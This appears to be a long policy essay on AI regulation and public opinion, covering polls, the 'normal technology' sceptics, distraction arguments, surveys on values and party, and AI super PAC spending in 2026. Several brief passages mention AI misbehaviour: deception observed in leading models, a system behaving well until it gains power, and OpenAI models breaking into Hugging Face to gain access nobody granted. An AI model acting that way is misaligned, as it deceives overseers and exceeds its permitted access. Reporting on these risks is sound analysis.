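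Echelon and Annenberg asked different questions. Echelon asked whom people trusted, comparing local leaders with "politicians in Congress", a phrase few Americans like. Annenberg asked who should lead, which is partly a question about which arrangement would work best if everyone did their job. A person can think that one national law makes sense for a product sold in every state and still expect Congress to write a bad one. Echelon also asked about the proposed moratorium on state AI laws and about children's safety online, which may have made state action more appealing.

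A three-to-one margin implies that fewer than 18% of voters trusted Congress more, so at least a third of the public probably wanted federal leadership without having more trust in Congress. This estimate is rough because it combines polls of different groups taken almost a year apart. People's answers may also change with the party in power. Once Democrats take over Congress, with Trump still president, each party will control only part of the federal government.

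## Why some people think the danger is exaggerated or misplaced

Anyone who thinks the danger from AI is small has a reason to oppose rules meant to reduce it, even if they trust the regulators. Some sceptics regard catastrophe as speculative and expect AI to spread slowly enough for ordinary institutions to adapt. Others think talk of catastrophe serves the AI companies and diverts attention from bias, surveillance and job losses. Leading writers in both groups still want AI regulated, and some want rules stricter than SB 1047.

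### AI as a normal technology

The argument that ordinary institutions can cope with AI comes mainly from *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They do not mean that it is minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

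Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades, even if the models improve quickly. They argue that inventing a method, turning it into products and getting organisations to adopt those products are separate steps, and each takes time. A hospital that wants to use a model, for example, has to find a suitable product, change how its staff work and satisfy its regulators.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely, but they think a capable system threatens people only if it also gains power, meaning the ability to change the world around it. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume it will gain power, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep it from gaining power, through audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and limits on what each system can access.

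Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to a well-known thought experiment, in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible seizes the world's resources to do so. They argue that a company would not give such a system important work until it had done well at less important work. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly would fail at that stage. One objection is that a system might behave well until it had enough power to misbehave. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it.

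"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes disaster by acting against its makers' intentions, a "speculative" risk. This means that the risk may turn out to be zero and that research could show whether it is. The asteroid YR4 posed a risk of this kind. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course to hit or it was not, and further measurements settled the question.

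Under this definition, a speculative risk can still deserve close attention. Astronomers tracked the asteroid YR4 closely because they were unsure about it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, complains in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the essay labels a risk speculative and then gives it low priority. AI is also harder to study than asteroids, because developers control who can test an unreleased model.

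### What Narayanan and Kapoor would regulate

Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, mandatory reporting of incidents, and legal protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers. They think these measures, which are similar to those in California's SB 53, would help whether or not they are right about AI. They also want safety regulation where competition does not make companies careful, though they generally prefer rules on how AI is used to rules on the models themselves.

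One of their examples is more favourable to regulation than they suggest. They say the careful self-driving car companies did best, with Waymo leading the market while Cruise, which took more risks, fell behind and shut down. But they also say a big reason for Cruise's decline was losing its licence. The market rewarded safety partly because a regulator could take an unsafe company's cars off the road.

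In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mainly criticise nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences to build models and bans on open-weight models. They argue that such rules would concentrate the market and make everyone depend on one barrier, which would fail as soon as somebody stole a model or found a cheaper way to train one. They would instead invest in resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm. Against AI-written scam emails, for example, they recommend better email filters and browser warnings, because a model has no way to distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a thief's.

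In May 2026 they explained which government interventions they consider "extraordinary". According to *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), an intervention needs more justification the more of these features it has:

- It restricts people because of harm that officials expect rather than harm that has occurred.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
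- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order.

Narayanan and Kapoor put voluntary testing before release low on this scale and think it could give defenders useful time to prepare. SB 1047 had the first two features but not the third, because a legislature debated and passed it. In Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many scholars who opposed the bill felt the government was exceeding its legitimate authority by acting on beliefs about AI that reasonable people reject. A review on the legal site Jotwell notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not cover laws on harms AI is already causing, such as deepfakes.

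### Researchers who doubt that superintelligence is near

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist when he told the Financial Times in 2023 that debate about existential risk was "very premature" until someone could design a system that learned as well as a cat. He opposed regulating research and development but accepted rules on products. Meta was then publishing open-weight models and stood to lose from rules on them. But LeCun also expressed doubts about language models that went against the interests of the company, which was spending billions on them.

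In September 2026, several Anthropic employees warned that the AI they were building could kill billions of people. The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that enlarging today's language models will not be nearly enough. As his title suggests, he does not conclude that the companies are harmless.

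This objection works well against a law meant only to prevent superintelligence, but it doesn't work well against most model rules. SB 1047, for example, dealt mainly with weapons and cyberattacks, and a model can help with those without exceeding human intelligence.

### The argument that catastrophe is a distraction

In *Scientific American* in 2023, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued for concentrating on present harms, such as wrongful arrests, growing surveillance and deepfake pornography. They said "end-of-humanity hype" drew attention away from these harms. A *Nature* editorial the same year called such narratives "fearmongering" and "not constructive". Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo had already raised the worry in *Nature* in 2016, and experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) said that vivid stories about superintelligence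 could distract people from more pressing problems.

Some skeptics also question companies' motives for warning about AI. A company that calls its product possibly the most dangerous in history is also saying that it is extremely powerful, which may attract investors. The company can also present itself as uniquely qualified to manage the danger. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) accuses technology "prophets" of claiming both that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can protect humanity from it.

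*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the argument that talk of extinction attracts investment in AI and so leads to neglect of present harms. The talk and the investment did rise together, but the paper offers a simpler explanation, which is that ChatGPT increased both. Even if the talk did bring in money, it would not follow that anyone neglected present harms as a result. Companies have their own reason to worry about those harms, because they can damage their brands.

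Yandle's point about the bootleggers also applies to warnings. A company that profits from a warning may still be right. In *The men building AI want us to fear it* (2026), Samrat X and Sharma write that AI leaders may have selfish reasons for their warnings but that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

People who make the distraction argument usually want strong regulation, so a legislator who quotes them to oppose all AI rules has usually misunderstood them. In March 2023 Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors responded to a call for a pause in AI development by asking for laws that would make developers disclose their training data and model designs. They also wanted developers to be accountable for what their systems produce. Both demands are for rules on models, and SB 53 includes neither. A 2023 paper from Chatham House, a British think tank, called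 for audits in advance and for assessments before anyone develops an AI application, arguing that some applications are not worth pursuing at all. Even SB 1047 did not require anyone to assess whether a model was worth building.

### Whether reading about extinction makes people forget present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Their three framing experiments, run between February and June 2024, involved 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

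Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
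|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's ability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's ability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none were true, about 3.5 (69 × 0.05) would still pass the usual 5% test by chance, which is why the adjusted figures matter.

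Only one of the seven changes suggests distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought the impact of immediate harms would be 0.42 points smaller, a result just short of significance at the 5% level after adjustment. On its own, this result would be some support for the distraction argument. But in the third experiment, which used the same question with 4,800 participants instead of 3,000, there was a small change in the opposite direction. In all groups, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

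The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about present harms. They are weaker evidence about the effect of months of such headlines. People rating each danger separately can also give both a high score, but legislators and funders have to choose because committee time and research grants are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the results leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

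California, at least, was able to address both catastrophic risk and other harms from AI. In autumn 2025, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which covers catastrophic risk, and a law on companion chatbots within about two weeks of each other. The argument that catastrophic risk distracts from other harms would be stronger against a federal deal that enacted a law on catastrophic risk in exchange for overriding state laws on those other harms.

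### What the absence of a catastrophe shows

Many people who doubt the danger reason that AI models have never caused a catastrophe, so one is unlikely soon and governments can wait for evidence before making rules. The premise is true, but a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is low.

Suppose the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe has been constant since ChatGPT appeared four years ago. If the chance were 1% a year, the probability of four years without a catastrophe would be

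0.99⁴ ≈ 96%

and if it were 0.1% a year, the probability would be 99.6%. Either way, four quiet years are what anyone should expect, so they barely help to tell the two apart. They do count against extreme pessimism, because a yearly chance of 50% would have left only about a 6% probability of getting this far. In reality the chance has not been constant either. The safety of a model that could not find serious software flaws tells us little about one that can.

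Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, somebody asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. The physicists who built the bomb had no earlier atomic explosions to learn from. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski that goes on to criticise fears of superintelligence, recounts that they calculated the answer and found a satisfactory margin of safety. They could do this because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody can yet do an equivalent calculation for a new AI model, so testing is the closest substitute.

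The longer history of technology gives the sceptics better evidence. In *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (2014), Beckstead and Ord, who take extinction risks very seriously, agree that the risks of new technologies have usually been small compared with the benefits. Past experience is least useful for judging unprecedented risks, however, and they add that such risks to large parts of the world may be an exception.

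Some warnings about AI have also proved false. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum named misinformation the world's most severe short-term risk. That December, Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. In the other 39, someone could have made similar content without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars. This is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of harm, including forecasts about the present harms that concern critics of talk about AI catastrophe.

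Those critics have another reason to be careful about arguing that evidence is missing, because opponents of rules on present harms make the same argument. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes Jacob Helberg, a Stanford adviser, dismissing concern about discrimination by AI as "a solution in search of a problem".

### The cost of waiting and the cost of a false alarm

Waiting for harm before regulating a technology creates a bias in the technology's favor. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, observes that an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and to go to identifiable people, while its harms tend to be delayed, diffuse and unexpected. By the time the harms are plain, many people depend on the technology. Governments are also slow, so a legislature that starts only after a disaster may take years to respond. The European Commission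 proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

False alarms can do harm too. The encryption rules at issue in the *Bernstein* case came from a fear that criminals would use the software, and the US government opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. Narayanan and Kapoor use this history to argue that restrictions justified by one new technology can become a permanent expansion of government power. A false alarm in 2019 did little harm. OpenAI held back the full version of its model GPT-2 for nine months over fears of misuse, then released it and reported no strong evidence of misuse.

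The price of a mistake therefore depends on the rule. Suppose a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage. A rule is worth having if the expected damage it prevents in a year exceeds its yearly cost, that is, if

chance of catastrophe > cost of rule / (share of the risk removed × $1 trillion)

The figures below are imaginary.

| Rule | Yearly cost | Share of the risk removed | Worth having if the yearly chance exceeds |
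|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reporting | $100 million | 5% | 0.2% |
| Pre-release approval | $20 billion | 25% | 8% |

Someone who puts the chance at 1% a year should support the first rule and oppose the second, so thinking the danger is exaggerated does not by itself justify opposing both.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations of this kind because AI risk has no past cases from which to estimate a probability, and forecasters' guesses differ enormously. But the comparison only requires deciding whether the chance is clearly below 0.2%, and great uncertainty makes it hard to be sure that it is. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price argues against the *Nature* editorial that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

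Their better objection is that some rules could increase the danger. If limits on powerful models deprive defenders of good tools while attackers obtain them anyway, the limits add to the risk and are unjustified however likely the danger is. This is a serious argument against licences and bans on open-weight models, but it does not apply to disclosure or incident reporting, both of which they support.

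### What 2026 did to the sceptics' claims

Of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, the one that AI will change the economy slowly has held up best. The journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about safety, conceded in May 2026 that unemployment was below 5% and that employment was rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Thompson (2026) nevertheless concluded in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that AI's risks were not those of a normal technology.

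Their reply in the May essay added an important qualification, that slow adoption protects workers but an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. In 2025 they had emphasised that automated searches for software flaws tend to favour defenders. They now said that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, and that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk.

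Events in October showed why the qualification matters. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how several groups used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. An attacker could use the flaw to take over the computer behind any website that had not installed the fix. Defenders found it first, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope. But Dan Lorenc said his team, which had heard only that something was coming, found the same flaw independently that night. Word of the fix also got out more than six hours early. Finding a flaw now takes hours, but the owners of millions of websites take much longer to repair it, so resilience depends on the same slow institutions that delay the adoption of AI.

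The claim that companies will test a system before giving it access to anything important also looks weaker, because OpenAI's models gained access nobody had given them when they broke into Hugging Face in July.

Sceptics now disagree most about recursive self-improvement. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the normal-technology framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, such as one caused by AI improving itself. He thought people should take that possibility seriously, but denied that any laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work. Newport dismisses self-improvement as an old science-fiction idea. That view is harder to maintain when the sponsors of the superintelligence ban say, with some support from the companies, that models already speed up AI research.

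In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. A person can therefore accept that AI will increasingly do AI research and still doubt that superintelligence will arrive within a few years. That person has reason to oppose an immediate ban but also to want better information from developers. The Federation of American Scientists goes somewhat further in *Converging Risks* (2026), arguing that policymakers will have to decide before they have definitive evidence.

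Critics who emphasise present harms have had to revise less, because most of their claims were about who benefits from talk of catastrophe. The idea that such talk is mainly marketing has become less convincing, since the talk has helped produce a Senate bill that would outlaw some of the AI companies' products. But these critics have not adopted Narayanan and Kapoor's position. Watters (2026) rejected the word "normal" itself in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a November talk on AI in education.

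## How values, party and paid campaigns shape opinion

People may oppose regulating AI models because the arguments against it persuade them, or they may oppose it for other reasons and pick up the arguments later. If arguments about lost cures and lost growth were the main cause of opposition, the people who expect the most from AI should be the most opposed to regulating it.

### Values and expected benefits

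*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) reports two surveys from April and May 2021. One covered 3,524 American adults. The other covered 425 students who had just finished a graduate AI course in an online Georgia Tech degree, nearly all of whom had worked in computing or another technical field. Respondents said on five-point scales whether AI would benefit them, whether it would benefit society, and whether it should be used, "carefully managed" and "regulated by the government".

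The surveys also measured four values, with four questions each:

- Individualism is the view that people should secure their own well-being without help or interference from society.
- Egalitarianism is the view that wealth and power should be more equal between groups.
- General risk aversion is a dislike of taking chances in everyday life.
- Techno-scepticism is discomfort with new technology and suspicion of the people who develop it.

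O'Shaughnessy and colleagues analyzed the public's answers with a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions estimated together. In this model, people's values and background affect whether they support using and governing AI, both directly and by changing how much benefit they expect from it.

To see which links mattered, the researchers estimated the model again without the effects of values, and once more without the effects of expected benefit on support. The table shows how much of the variation in people's answers each version explained.

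| Version of the model | Using AI | Careful management | Government regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 47% | 24% | 20% |
| Without the effects of values | 46% | 9% | 8% |
| Without the effects of expected benefit | 77% | 22% | 19% |

Removing values from the model cut the share of variation in support for regulation that it explained by more than half, while removing expected benefit reduced it only slightly. The increase to 77% is misleading. Expecting benefits and wanting to use AI are so closely related that, without a direct link between them, the model could reproduce the pattern only by overstating the effects of values, and it fitted the data worse overall. The percentages are therefore rough, but they agree with the model's direct estimates, in which expected benefit strongly predicted support for using AI but was much less related to support for governing it.

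Expecting benefits from AI can lead people to support or oppose regulation. Someone who hopes AI will cure diseases may fear that rules will delay the cure, or may want rules so that a scandal does not discredit the technology. People with higher incomes, city dwellers and people with analytical jobs expected more benefit for themselves and were more likely to want AI regulated. Older and more conservative people expected less benefit and were less keen on using AI, yet were less supportive of regulation.

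A campaign that convinces people AI will benefit them may therefore make them more willing to use it without making them more opposed to regulating it. That would make the innovation argument less effective at turning the public against regulation, though it has no bearing on whether the argument is correct.

#### Individualism and egalitarianism

The two political values in the model come from a theory by the anthropologist Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky, the political scientist whose work on trial and error Thierer uses. They proposed that people judge a danger partly by what it implies about how society should be organised. An individualist has a reason to resist the idea that a technology is dangerous, because accepting it may also mean accepting that the government should control the technology. An egalitarian may be quick to see danger in a technology that makes powerful people more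 powerful.

Individualists were more supportive of using AI, as they tend to be with other technologies. Egalitarians were also more supportive, even of AI weapons, although they are usually warier of new technology. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that people may have expected automated systems to weaken some unfair hierarchies. Many Americans had probably heard little about biased algorithms in 2021, so this belief may not have lasted.

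The comparison in the table removed all four values at once, so the whole fall from 20% to 8% cannot be attributed to individualism alone. The full model also left 80% of the variation in support for regulation unexplained. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues assumed that values shape opinions about AI and not the reverse. They argue that AI was too small a part of public life to change anyone's basic outlook, but they acknowledge that models with different causal directions could fit the same data.

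Lundgren and Tallberg's December 2025 survey of seven countries found no significant link between support for regulation and people's position on a left–right scale that included self-reliance. The two results are hard to compare because the scales differ and one survey covered a single country. The results may differ because people who knew little about AI in 2021 answered from their general outlook, while people in 2025 had used chatbots and read about them for three years.

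#### "Carefully managed" and "regulated by the government"

Both the students and the public supported careful management more than government regulation. The students were keener than the public on using AI, by 1.17 points on the five-point scale, and on careful management, by 0.28 points. The two groups' support for government regulation differed by only 0.02 points. Technical training apparently made people neither more nor less supportive of government regulation.

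The public's opinions were much the same on medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and automated weapons, while the students distinguished more sharply between them. Many members of the public seem to have applied one general attitude to every use of AI. None of the questions was about duties on model developers, but people who barely distinguish between such different uses are unlikely to have had a separate opinion about those duties.

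### Left and right in Britain and Germany

In Britain, political outlook affects what people think of AI much more than whether they want laws on it. *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the British Social Attitudes report, compares the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third, about 1,080 people in each. Respondents rated how beneficial and how worrying they found eight uses of AI. The right-wing group was more favourable to seven of them, and both groups were equally negative about driverless cars.

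The left and right differed most over using AI to decide who is eligible for welfare. On a scale from −3 to 3, where a positive score means benefits outweigh concerns, the left gave it −0.6 and the right 0.2. Discrimination in this use worried 23% of people on the left and 8% of people on the right.

Yet when asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 76% of respondents on the left and 70% on the right chose laws and regulations. Assurance from a government regulator was less popular, at 58% and 55%. Household income and digital skills predicted these answers better than politics did. Overall, the share choosing laws rose from 62% in 2023 to 72%.

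The report also compares "libertarians" with "authoritarians", and 77% of the libertarians chose laws, compared with 67% of the authoritarians. In British Social Attitudes, a libertarian is someone who puts personal freedom above order and tradition. Many such people are comfortable with taxes and regulation, so the finding does not contradict the libertarian case against regulation.

The question measures resistance imperfectly. People who are already comfortable with AI may not choose laws even if they don't object to them, and people who would find a law reassuring may still consider it too expensive. The 28% who did not choose laws are therefore not a count of opponents, and some of the 72% who did may be opponents.

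#### Who said no in Germany

A German survey asked more directly whether there should be legal requirements for AI. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people, conducted in June 2023 while the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. About 90% said yes, including 94% of people intending to vote for the left and 88% of those intending to vote for the right, the same six-point gap as in Britain.

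Cremaschi and colleagues used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow from one answer to another means that knowing the first helps predict the second. A computer found most of the arrows by searching for the diagram that best fitted the data, though the researchers ruled some out in advance, such as an arrow from someone's opinion of AI to their age. The arrows leading to support for legal requirements came from voting intention, whether the person had recently seen anything about AI in the media, and whether they thought the EU's planned rules were too strict.

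People's opinion of the EU's rules was the best predictor of the three. Only 73% of those who called the rules too strict wanted legal requirements, compared with 93% of those who called them not strict enough. This suggests that resistance comes from dislike of particular rules, as with SB 1047. But the network's estimates also allow a calculation in the other direction, from the people who said no to what they thought of the EU's rules. For each opinion of the rules, the share of all opponents is

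share of the public with that opinion × share of them who said no / 0.0996

where 0.0996 is the share of the whole public who said no.

| Opinion of the EU's rules | Share of the public | Of these, wanted no legal requirements | Share of all opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 49% | 8% | 38% |
| Too strict | 11% | 27% | 31% |
| Not strict enough | 32% | 7% | 21% |
| Don't know | 8% | 12% | 10% |

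Fewer than a third of the people who rejected legal requirements thought the EU's rules were too strict. Almost 60% thought the rules were appropriate or not strict enough, which is hard to reconcile with wanting no rules. Some may have misheard or been thinking of something else, and others probably had no settled view. About 77% of the sample had never heard of the EU's rules.

Other results connect opposition with a lack of interest. Support for legal requirements was 92% among people who had seen something about AI in the media and 82% among those who had not. Among political groups, support was lowest, at 84%, in the one that included people who did not intend to vote. When only a tenth of the public opposes regulation, many of those opponents may be people who aren't following the subject.

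### Whether AI is becoming a party issue

Small gaps between left and right can grow once politicians start to compete over an issue. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, in *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, argue that this could easily happen with AI. They asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians who would win and who would lose from the technology, such as whether it would lower prices or replace workers. Using latent class analysis, which groups people by similar patterns of answers, they found four types of respondents. According to Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, people at one end expected AI to help workers and lower prices, while those at the other expected companies to use it to replace workers and save money.

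People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay job losses, while the more hopeful preferred policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining. These beliefs also lined up with party preferences. This is evidence of a partisan divide over who gains from AI and over jobs policy, but it is weaker evidence of a divide over rules on models, since someone can favour retraining over job protection and still want developers to test for dangerous abilities.

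The survey was also taken only once, so it cannot show whether parties are changing people's beliefs or people are choosing parties that fit their beliefs. Magistro (2026), in *Mapping the Mindsets*, announced a two-year project to track such beliefs among Americans, which should help answer this question.

So far, the parties disagree more about who should make the rules than about whether there should be any. Toscano and Stone ran an experiment on this in their survey of almost 6,200 Americans. They told each respondent that a Republican or Democratic candidate in their district held one of three positions, and asked whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. The positions were making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, and speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centres. Toscano and Stone assigned the party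 and the position at random.

Liability was popular with both Trump and Harris voters. In the 17 states where Trump did best, Republican voters turned against Republican candidates who supported preemption, but in the states where he did worst, they favoured such candidates.

Preemption takes power from whoever runs the state, which would explain this difference more easily than a general belief in small government. It would restrict a Republican legislature in Tennessee and a Democratic one in California. Similarly, Democrats had more confidence in federal regulators than Republicans did under Biden, and less under Trump.

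Toscano and Stone work for an organization that campaigns against preemption, and people are poor judges of what would change their vote, so the reported effects may be exaggerated. But exaggeration alone would not explain why Republicans in different states reported effects in opposite directions, so the contrast between states is more believable than the size of any one effect.

### Solution aversion

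People may also doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the proposed solutions. The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay named this tendency "solution aversion" and tested it in *Solution Aversion* (2014). In one experiment, American participants read a scientific statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. Some also read about a remedy based on government regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions, while others read about a free-market remedy, such as new green technology.

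Republicans' belief in the scientific claim depended on which remedy they read about, even though the claim was the same for everyone. Among Republicans who read about the free-market remedy, 55% thought temperatures would rise by at least the stated amount, compared with 22% of those who read about regulation. Democrats' beliefs did not depend on the remedy.

Democrats may have had no objection to either remedy, so Campbell and Kay also ran an experiment in which the unwelcome remedy was conservative. Participants read about violent home break-ins, along with an argument for either looser or tighter gun laws. Supporters of gun control rated break-ins as less of a problem when the proposed answer was looser gun laws. Solution aversion is therefore not limited to conservatives. The experiments used modest samples, though, and the exact size of the effects is uncertain.

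The tendency is sometimes rational. If every description of a danger comes with a request for new powers, a reader may reasonably wonder whether the danger has been exaggerated. Many people who suspect AI companies of using frightening stories to get favourable rules reason this way.

#### Whether it applies to AI

No published experiment appears to have tested solution aversion on AI, though one would be easy to run. All participants would read the same account of a danger, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Randomly assigned groups would then read about different remedies, such as a federal licence, compulsory insurance or voluntary testing. If people who dislike regulation rated the danger lower when the proposed remedy was a licence, that would be evidence of solution aversion.

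Existing surveys provide only limited and conflicting evidence. In the German survey, 31% of people who thought the EU's rules were too strict strongly feared that AI would become uncontrollable, compared with 60% of those who thought the rules were not strict enough. Solution aversion could explain this gap, but so could the more obvious possibility that fear of AI leads people to want stricter rules.

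The American survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues is some evidence against solution aversion. If the effect were strong, conservatives who dislike regulation should have played down AI's problems and been relatively enthusiastic about the technology. They were more hesitant than liberals about using it, but still opposed regulation.

If solution aversion affects opinion on AI, proposals such as the Sanders–Casar ban could make some conservatives less willing to believe warnings that would also support much milder rules. Supporters of disclosure or insurance rules would then have a reason to present their remedy when they describe the danger, before someone else proposes a more drastic one.

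### The campaign against SB 1047

Opponents of California's SB 1047 ran the first large campaign against a rule on AI models in 2024, and aimed much of it at officials. Andreessen Horowitz published warnings to startups, and opponents set up a website that helped people write to legislators. OpenAI, Google and Meta sent letters of objection. In August, eight Democratic members of Congress from California urged Governor Newsom to veto the bill if it passed, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed".

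There is little evidence that any of this changed public opinion. The AI Policy Institute's polls found about as much support for the bill in September as in July. The Chamber of Commerce reported much lower support, but its figure reflected how it had described the bill.

The campaign also failed to stop the legislature from passing the bill, although it contributed to the August amendments that weakened it. Governor Newsom then vetoed the bill for his own stated reasons, and nobody can say how much the lobbying influenced him. Most polls still showed more voters for the bill than against it when it failed, so the campaign could succeed without winning over the public.

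### Leading the Future and Public First

In the 2026 elections, the AI industry went beyond lobbying over a single bill and began helping to elect legislators, mostly through super PACs. These political committees may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. By April 2026, the network said it had raised more than $140 million (Axios, 2026, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*).

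Its purpose was to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them, according to Stan (2026) in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*. It followed the example of Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry that spent heavily in 2024 to defeat critics and reward allies in both parties.

The rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that the money not go towards elections. Both networks have separate arms for supporting Republicans and Democrats.

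AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, most of it before November, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) and the other reports. Opponents of regulation spent only part of this total, which also includes spending by Public First, a group that supports regulation. In the most expensive race, supporters of regulation spent about twice as much as opponents.

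### What the advertisements said

Many of the advertisements had little to do with AI. In the Republican primary for Texas's 10th District, Leading the Future's Republican arm called Chris Gober a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) noted that the advertisement did not mention AI explicitly and came closest with a line about investing in Texas technology to "defeat China". Voters who saw it did not learn what Gober thought of state AI laws.

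Leading the Future also used subjects other than AI to attack Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act. Some of its advertisements criticised his past job at Palantir, a data company whose software immigration officers use. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir, was one of the network's backers. The message suited a Democratic primary, where many voters disliked Trump's immigration policy and few were likely to punish a candidate for regulating AI.

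The network did argue for its policy through its sister organisation, Build American AI, which announced a $10 million campaign for a national AI law in late 2025. But advertisements that avoid the subject can do little to change opinion on it, and avoiding it suggests that the network's strategists did not expect opposition to AI rules to win many votes.

Toscano and Stone's survey, which showed people statements by public figures without naming the speakers, helps explain why. Among voters, 35% agreed and 21% disagreed with a statement by David Sacks about cutting red tape so that American companies win. Voters split almost evenly on Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing. The most popular statement, with 60% agreement, was Pope Leo XIV's call for AI builders to cultivate moral discernment. A campaign against regulation could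 therefore find a message that more voters liked than disliked, but its opponents had more popular ones.

### How the candidates fared

The table shows some of the main races. The Texas and North Carolina figures come from Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026), and the others from Stan.

| Race | Spending by AI super PACs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Texas 10th District, Republican primary | $750,000 for Chris Gober | Won |
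| Texas 8th District, Republican primary | $500,000 for Jessica Steinmann | Won |
| North Carolina 1st District, Republican primary | $500,000 for Laurie Buckhout | Won |
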